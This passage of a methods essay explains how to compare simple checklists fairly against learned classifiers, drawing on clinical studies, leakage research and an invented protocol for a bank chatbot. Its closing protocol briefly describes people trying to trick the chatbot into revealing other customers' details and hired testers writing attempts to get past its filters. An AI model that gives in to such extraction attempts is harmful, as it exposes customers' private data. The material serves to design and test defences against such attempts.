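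The inputs are the most consistent guide to whether a simple rule will match a more complex system. A short rule does about as well as anything else when two or three facts carry most of the information, as in the bail and COMPAS data. The more complex system tends to do better when it has useful information that the checklist lacks, even if its formula is an ordinary weighted sum, as with Corll's detector. But the number of inputs is a poor measure of how informative they are. The Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index both use laboratory results and nursing assessments, which NEWS doesn't, and neither clearly beat it.

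Boosted trees beat regression by 5.6 points for kidney patients, probably because they could use combinations of the yes-or-no inputs that both models shared. This was the complex model's largest lead in the seven clinical tasks, and it came on one of the smaller data sets, which counts against sample size as a predictor of that lead. A large sample lets a flexible model find complicated patterns only if the data contain them, and in the bail data the forest had no visible advantage even with 165,000 cases.

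Label quality doesn't explain well when simple rules match learned classifiers. The outcome that eCARTv5 predicts includes clinicians' own decisions, which by Hand's argument should favour the simpler score. But those decisions may have helped eCARTv5 instead, because its inputs include tests that doctors order when they are worried about a patient.

Distribution shift also fails to predict when a simple rule will match a learned classifier. eCARTv5 still outperformed NEWS in hospitals far from the ones it was trained on, and one of Zhang and colleagues' short checklists did worse than chance when it was moved from British to Canadian cystic fibrosis patients. In Kale and Vishwanath's agent tests, the simpler word-count filter, at the old threshold, lost far more of its detections in new applications than the retrained probe did. The filter may have learned strings that change from one application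 to the next, whereas a breathing rate means much the same in Illinois and Florida.

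## Designing a fair comparison

Several of the comparisons so far gave one side an advantage. Zhang and colleagues left most settings of their boosted trees at the defaults, the models compared with COMPAS were trained on records from the same county as the test cases, and the Yale study scored every method on the outcome that eCARTv5's developers had trained it to predict. Research Information's *Nine ways a paper tells you it won’t reproduce* lists leakage, weak baselines and circular evaluation among the faults that authors can fix only by rerunning the study. A team can avoid most of these problems by taking the steps below in order.

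### Costs and margins before results

Before anyone sees a result, the team should write down what happens after a flag, how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and how large an advantage it would give up to keep the checklist. Otherwise people can pick whichever standard their favourite method meets.

In *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome*, Hentati Isacsson, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues (2024) studied 6,695 patients at a Stockholm clinic who took a 12-week course of internet therapy for depression, panic disorder or social anxiety. They wanted to predict by week four who would not improve enough, so that therapists could change the treatment in time. They counted a prediction as useful if its balanced accuracy (BA) was at least 0.67. They had a good reason to choose this level, because in an earlier randomised trial, fewer treatments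 failed when therapists adjusted them using warnings from a handmade decision tree with that BA.

The trial's patients had insomnia, so the same level may not apply to depression or panic disorder. The trial also tested only one tree, so it can't show whether a BA of 0.60 would have helped just as much. The 0.67 standard is only for judging whether a prediction is worth using. The team needed a separate margin to decide whether a simple model matches a complex one, but doesn't give one.

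The choice of margin would have mattered. The team's best model, a random forest, beat a regression on weekly symptoms, age and sex by 0.029. It beat a regression with the same inputs as the forest by 0.017, and by 0.005 when the researchers left out patients with missing outcomes instead of estimating those outcomes. With a margin of 0.02, the forest wins the first comparison and ties the other two, even before allowing for chance. The team built 1,680 models and didn't register its analyses in advance, so nobody can tell which comparison it would have chosen.

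### The ladder of comparators

The team should then compare the complex classifier with several simpler methods, because each one tests a different explanation for its success.

| Comparator | What a clear win over it shows |
|---|---|
| Chance | The classifier has learned something |
| Best single item | Combining items is worthwhile |
| Existing checklist | Replacing current practice would improve accuracy |
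| Checklist tuned on the same data | The gain takes more than fitting to local cases |
| Logistic regression | The gain takes more than a weighted sum |

For the bottom rung, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, propose flagging a random share of the cases and choosing the share with the best expected score. For BA the share makes no difference, since every share scores 0.5. For F1 the best share is 100%, and the baseline is

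2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence)

This is 0.04 when 2% of cases are unsafe, but 0.90 for the 200 mostly unsafe plans on which NEXUS scored 0.881.

In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when medical researchers leave out strong baselines or build them carelessly. They call a baseline strong if people can follow its reasoning directly, it is tuned for the task, and its evaluation includes a measure related to clinical use. They chose five recent, well-cited papers and fitted such baselines for four of them.

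One of these papers predicted COVID-19 test results with boosted trees but did not compare them with a simpler model. Wolfrath and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same data and got very similar results. All the inputs were yes-or-no facts, such as having a fever or having met an infected person, so a checklist would have been easy to test. Neither team tried one.

Another paper used a transformer to detect heart disease in the Cleveland dataset of 303 patients, which many of these studies use. It reported 96% accuracy. Wolfrath and colleagues' rebuilt version reached 90%, and their regression reached 87%. If they tested on a tenth of the data, as the original paper did, their test set had about 30 patients, and the rebuilt transformer classified one more patient correctly than the regression.

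Five papers can't show how common weak baselines are, though Wolfrath and colleagues consider the five typical.

### Crossing the inputs with the formula

The team can test each method on each set of inputs to find out whether a complex classifier gains from its formula or from its extra inputs. The therapy study nearly followed this design, with linear regression as the simple method. The table gives BA at week four. The fuller set of inputs adds facts such as how active patients were in the programme and how well they did their homework.

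| Inputs | Linear regression | Average of nine other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly symptoms, age and sex | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Fuller set, chosen by experts | 0.790 | 0.782 |

Differences down a column come from the inputs, and differences across a row come from the formula. The extra inputs raised the regression's BA by 0.012, while changing the formula made little difference on average. Five of the nine algorithms are linear, which narrows the contrast between formulas. The random forest reached 0.807 on the fuller set, so a flexible formula may have helped a little there. The study didn't run the trial's handmade tree on these patients, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.807 doesn't come from a direct comparison.

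Unequal inputs can also make a simple rule look better than it is. In *Machine Learning Models for Point-of-Care Diagnostics of Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied hospital patients in Taipei with high creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A high level can mean a sudden injury or a long-standing disease. A simple rule flags a sudden injury if today's level is more than 1.5 times an earlier one. The seven learned models had 26 inputs, including today's creatinine but not the earlier level.

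On 1,331 patients, the rule had an AUC of 0.94 and the models had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.74. Chen and colleagues left the earlier level out of the models because they wanted them to work for patients who have no recent test. That is a sensible aim, but we can't tell from this result whether a rule or a model makes better use of the same information. To find out, someone would have to give the models the earlier level as well.

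### Equal effort and equal false alarms

Both methods should get the same amount of tuning. One of the papers that Wolfrath and colleagues re-examined predicted deaths from COVID-19, which occurred in 1.83% of cases. Its neural network was designed to handle such rare outcomes, but the simpler models it beat were not. The network's AUC was about 0.70. When Wolfrath and colleagues weighted deaths more heavily in a logistic regression, its AUC was about 0.83, and it correctly predicted about one and a half times as many deaths as the network, with slightly lower accuracy.

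The kidney study also tuned its forests and boosted trees but left logistic regression at its default settings. The regression's AUC was 0.71 and the forest's was 0.74. Tuning may explain some of that gap, but a support vector machine, another learned classifier, also reached 0.74 at its default settings.

Thresholds can make a larger difference than tuning. In the same study, naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as unrelated, ranked patients almost as well as the forest, with an AUC of 0.73. But at the thresholds the researchers used, naive Bayes caught 27% of the injuries with a false alarm rate of 7%, for a BA of 0.60, while the forest caught 54% with a false alarm rate of 18%, for a BA of 0.68. Most of that gap in BA would probably disappear if both methods had the same false alarm rate.

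When two models use different thresholds, which one wins can also depend on the measure. Wolfrath and colleagues compared a regression with a published combination of several models for predicting death after stomach-cancer surgery. The regression caught more of the deaths (47% against 43%), but the combination was more accurate overall (84% against 81%). Balanced accuracy works out to about 0.66 for both.

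The team can make the comparison fair by matching the learned classifier's false-alarm rate to the checklist's, much as Fomin did with prompt detectors, or by applying the weight it assigned to misses at the start. It should choose the thresholds on cases used in neither the fitting nor the final test. If it tries 50 thresholds on the test cases and keeps the best, some of the apparent gain will be due to luck.

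### Labels that contain the rule

The kidney study has a second problem. Specialists on the research team decided which patients truly had an injury by checking whether creatinine had risen to more than 1.5 times its level on an earlier test. If there was no earlier test, they assumed the kidneys had been normal and counted the patient as injured. The rule uses almost the same definition, so its AUC of 0.94 mostly measures how well the two definitions agree.

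This put the models at a disadvantage. They were meant for patients with no creatinine result from the previous week, who made up about 70% of the test patients. Some of these patients counted as injured only because their kidneys were assumed to have been normal. If a model correctly identified long-standing disease in such a patient, its answer would have been scored as wrong. A later outcome, such as whether the kidneys recovered over the following weeks, might have given a fairer test.

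Mănescu, Tudor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning on Simulation-Derived Biomechanical Features for Hamstrings–Quadriceps Imbalance Detection*, openly used a rule to create their labels. They simulated 573 runs by 160 virtual runners and looked for an imbalance between the muscles at the front and back of the thigh. They labelled runs as imbalanced using cut-offs on three measures: the balance of the two muscle groups, the difference between the knees, and how much the muscles worked against each other. They then flipped about 5% of the labels at random to imitate mistakes in real data.

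| Method | BA |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, all inputs | 0.943 |
| Boosted trees, the three label measures only | 0.926 |
| The rule, converted to a continuous score | 0.902 |
| Boosted trees, without the three label measures | 0.823 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 |

The plain rule agrees with every label except the flipped ones, so its BA should be about 0.95. No method should do better on average, because random flips can't be predicted. The trees' BA of 0.943 suggests that they learned the rule. They beat the continuous score, but the conversion seems to have made that score less accurate. The regression did badly at least partly because a muscle ratio can be too low or too high, and a straight line can't represent both. Three yes-or-no inputs for the cut-offs would have fixed that.

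Mănescu and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and argue that the trees add reliable probabilities and a better ranking of borderline runs. Their test without the three label measures is a good check, and it shows that the other inputs carry some information. In simulated data, though, that connection presumably comes from how the team built the simulation.

Labels can also favour the more complex model. In the therapy study, 1,017 patients were missing a final outcome, so the researchers estimated it with a random forest. This may be why the forest's lead over regression shrank from 0.017 to 0.005 without those estimates. The change is small enough to be due to chance, and published advice supports estimating outcomes this way. But Hentati Isacsson and colleagues accept that the method may have favoured random forests.

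### Leaks between training and testing

Leakage occurs when the way researchers collect or prepare the data creates a link between the inputs and the outcome that won't exist in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields.

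Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is civil war prediction, where political scientists believed that random forests and similar models far outperformed logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the four papers in their review that made this claim. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so the two sets were no longer separate. Two others misused a dataset with values already filled in. The fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome, which made its predictions nearly perfect. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

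Kapoor and Narayanan point out that leakage raises the scores of simple models too. It probably helps flexible models more, because they can pick up fainter traces of the outcome. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so researchers making a fair comparison should publish their code and, where privacy allows, their data. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leaks into eight types, which can serve as a list of things to check.

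| Type of leak | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Testing on the cases used for fitting |
| Joint preparation | Filling gaps in training and test data together |
| Joint choice of inputs | Keeping the inputs that best predict the outcome in all the data |
| Duplicates | The same message in both sets |
| Inputs that reveal the outcome | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
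| Testing on the past | Fitting to cases from 2025 and testing on 2024 |
| Related cases | Images of one patient in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

### Later cases, other sites and subgroups

Even a test without leaks shows only how the methods perform on cases like those in the test set. The team should at least test on later cases. When Chen and colleagues did so, the forest's AUC was 0.74 on the later patients and 0.76 in repeated tests on the earlier ones.

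Testing at another hospital can change which model looks better. In Cleveland, the heart-disease transformer was three percentage points more accurate than regression, but at other sites regression was more accurate, at 74% against 70%. Regression caught more of the disease at those sites but also raised more false alarms, so the two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.725 and 0.720). The transformer had lost its lead but was not clearly worse.

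Wolfrath and colleagues also describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis. The teams built models with data on 40,336 patients from two hospitals, and the winners had an AUC of 0.868 in cross-validation. At a third hospital, with 24,819 patients, the top five teams all scored below zero on the organisers' measure of clinical usefulness. Wolfrath and colleagues think less complex models would have been more consistent across hospitals. They may be right, but they don't report how a simple model scored at the third hospital, so we can't tell from the competition.

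Subgroup results matter as much for checklists as for learned models. Zhang and colleagues' kidney checklist, for example, missed deaths among Black men. Each subgroup result needs its own uncertainty interval because most test sets contain few unsafe cases from any one group.

### Accuracy, net benefit and running costs

The final report should give the difference in balanced accuracy, with uncertainty intervals, for both the head-to-head and the add-on comparisons, and state how the checklist and classifier were combined in the add-on comparison. It should also give sensitivity and specificity separately, and net benefit calculated using the relative weight of misses and false alarms that the team fixed in advance.

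Net benefit is hard to judge without the figure for flagging every case. Mănescu and colleagues report a net benefit of 0.34 for the boosted trees at a threshold of 20%, and 0.28 for the continuous rule score. But 271 of the 573 runs had the imbalance label, so flagging every run would give a net benefit of 0.473 − 0.527 × 0.25, which is also 0.34. The trees' published sensitivity and specificity would give about 0.43 at their usual cut-off, so the reported 0.34 may be a mistake.

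The classifier's gain in accuracy also has to justify the cost of computing, data feeds, retraining and the time people spend auditing its decisions. These costs are easier to compare with errors when both are in the same unit. If a miss costs $200 and the classifier costs $40,000 a year more than the checklist, it has to prevent 200 more misses a year than the checklist to break even, assuming both produce the same number of false alarms.

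### False ties

Many of these precautions stop a complex model from looking better than it is. A careless comparison can also hide a real advantage, most easily by including too few unsafe cases. Suppose that, of every 100 unsafe cases, the complex model truly catches 10 more than the checklist, and the two methods disagree on 20. A test with 50 unsafe cases has only a 37% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. With 200 unsafe cases, the chance is about 90%.

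Poor tuning can have the same effect, and so can yes-or-no inputs like those Zhang and colleagues gave their boosted trees. The team can also refit the complex model on half of the training data. If it performs clearly better with all the data, more data would probably improve it further, and a tie today might not last.

However, two models sometimes perform about equally well even with a lot of data. Chen and colleagues cite a study of more than 1.6 million hospital stays in which regression predicted kidney injury slightly better than a random forest.

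### A protocol for an invented bank chatbot

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers questions about customers' accounts, and some people try to trick it into revealing another customer's details. The bank flags any message that matches at least one of 12 word patterns, and is considering a learned filter. The figures below are invented.

| Item | What the bank writes down before the test |
|---|---|
| Decision | A staff member reviews each flagged message before the chatbot answers. |
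| Unsafe cases | Attempts to get another customer's details, about 1% of 400,000 messages a year, or 4,000. |
| Costs | A needless review costs $4 and a miss costs $200, so one miss equals 50 false alarms. Net benefit uses a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. |
| Margin | The learned filter costs $40,000 a year more to run and audit. To break even it must catch 200 more attempts a year, or 5 percentage points of sensitivity. At equal false-alarm rates, this is 0.025 in BA. |
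| Comparators | Chance, the best single pattern, the current list, a checklist refitted to the bank's messages, and logistic regression. |
| Inputs | Short set: the 12 patterns. Full set: the whole message and the account's recent history. The refitted checklist and the learned filter each try both sets. |
| Tuning | Each method gets two weeks of an engineer's time and up to 100 trial settings, using messages from January to August. |
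| Thresholds | The current list flags 1% of legitimate messages. The engineers set the other methods as close to that rate as possible on September's messages. If the refitted checklist then beats the current list, it becomes the main comparator. |
| Labels | Two people read every message that any method flags, plus a random 5,000 of the rest. They don't see the patterns, the scores or which method raised the flag. |
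| Leaks | The engineers remove near-copies of training messages from the test and exclude any input recorded after the message arrived. |
| Test | The next 50,000 messages, with about 500 attempts. If the main comparator and the learned filter are equally good and disagree on 15% of attempts, the comparator has about an 82% chance of passing. |
| Subgroups and attackers | Separate results for messages in Spanish and for customers over 70, and for 200 attempts that hired testers write to get past each filter. |
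| Results | Head-to-head and add-on differences in BA with 95% intervals, where the add-on rule is "flag if either method does". Also misses, false alarms, and net benefit beside that of flagging everyone. |
| Decision rule | If the whole interval for the learned filter's extra sensitivity is below 5 points, the bank uses the checklist. If the whole interval is above 5 points, it switches to the learned filter. Otherwise it uses the checklist for now and repeats the test on another 50,000 messages. |
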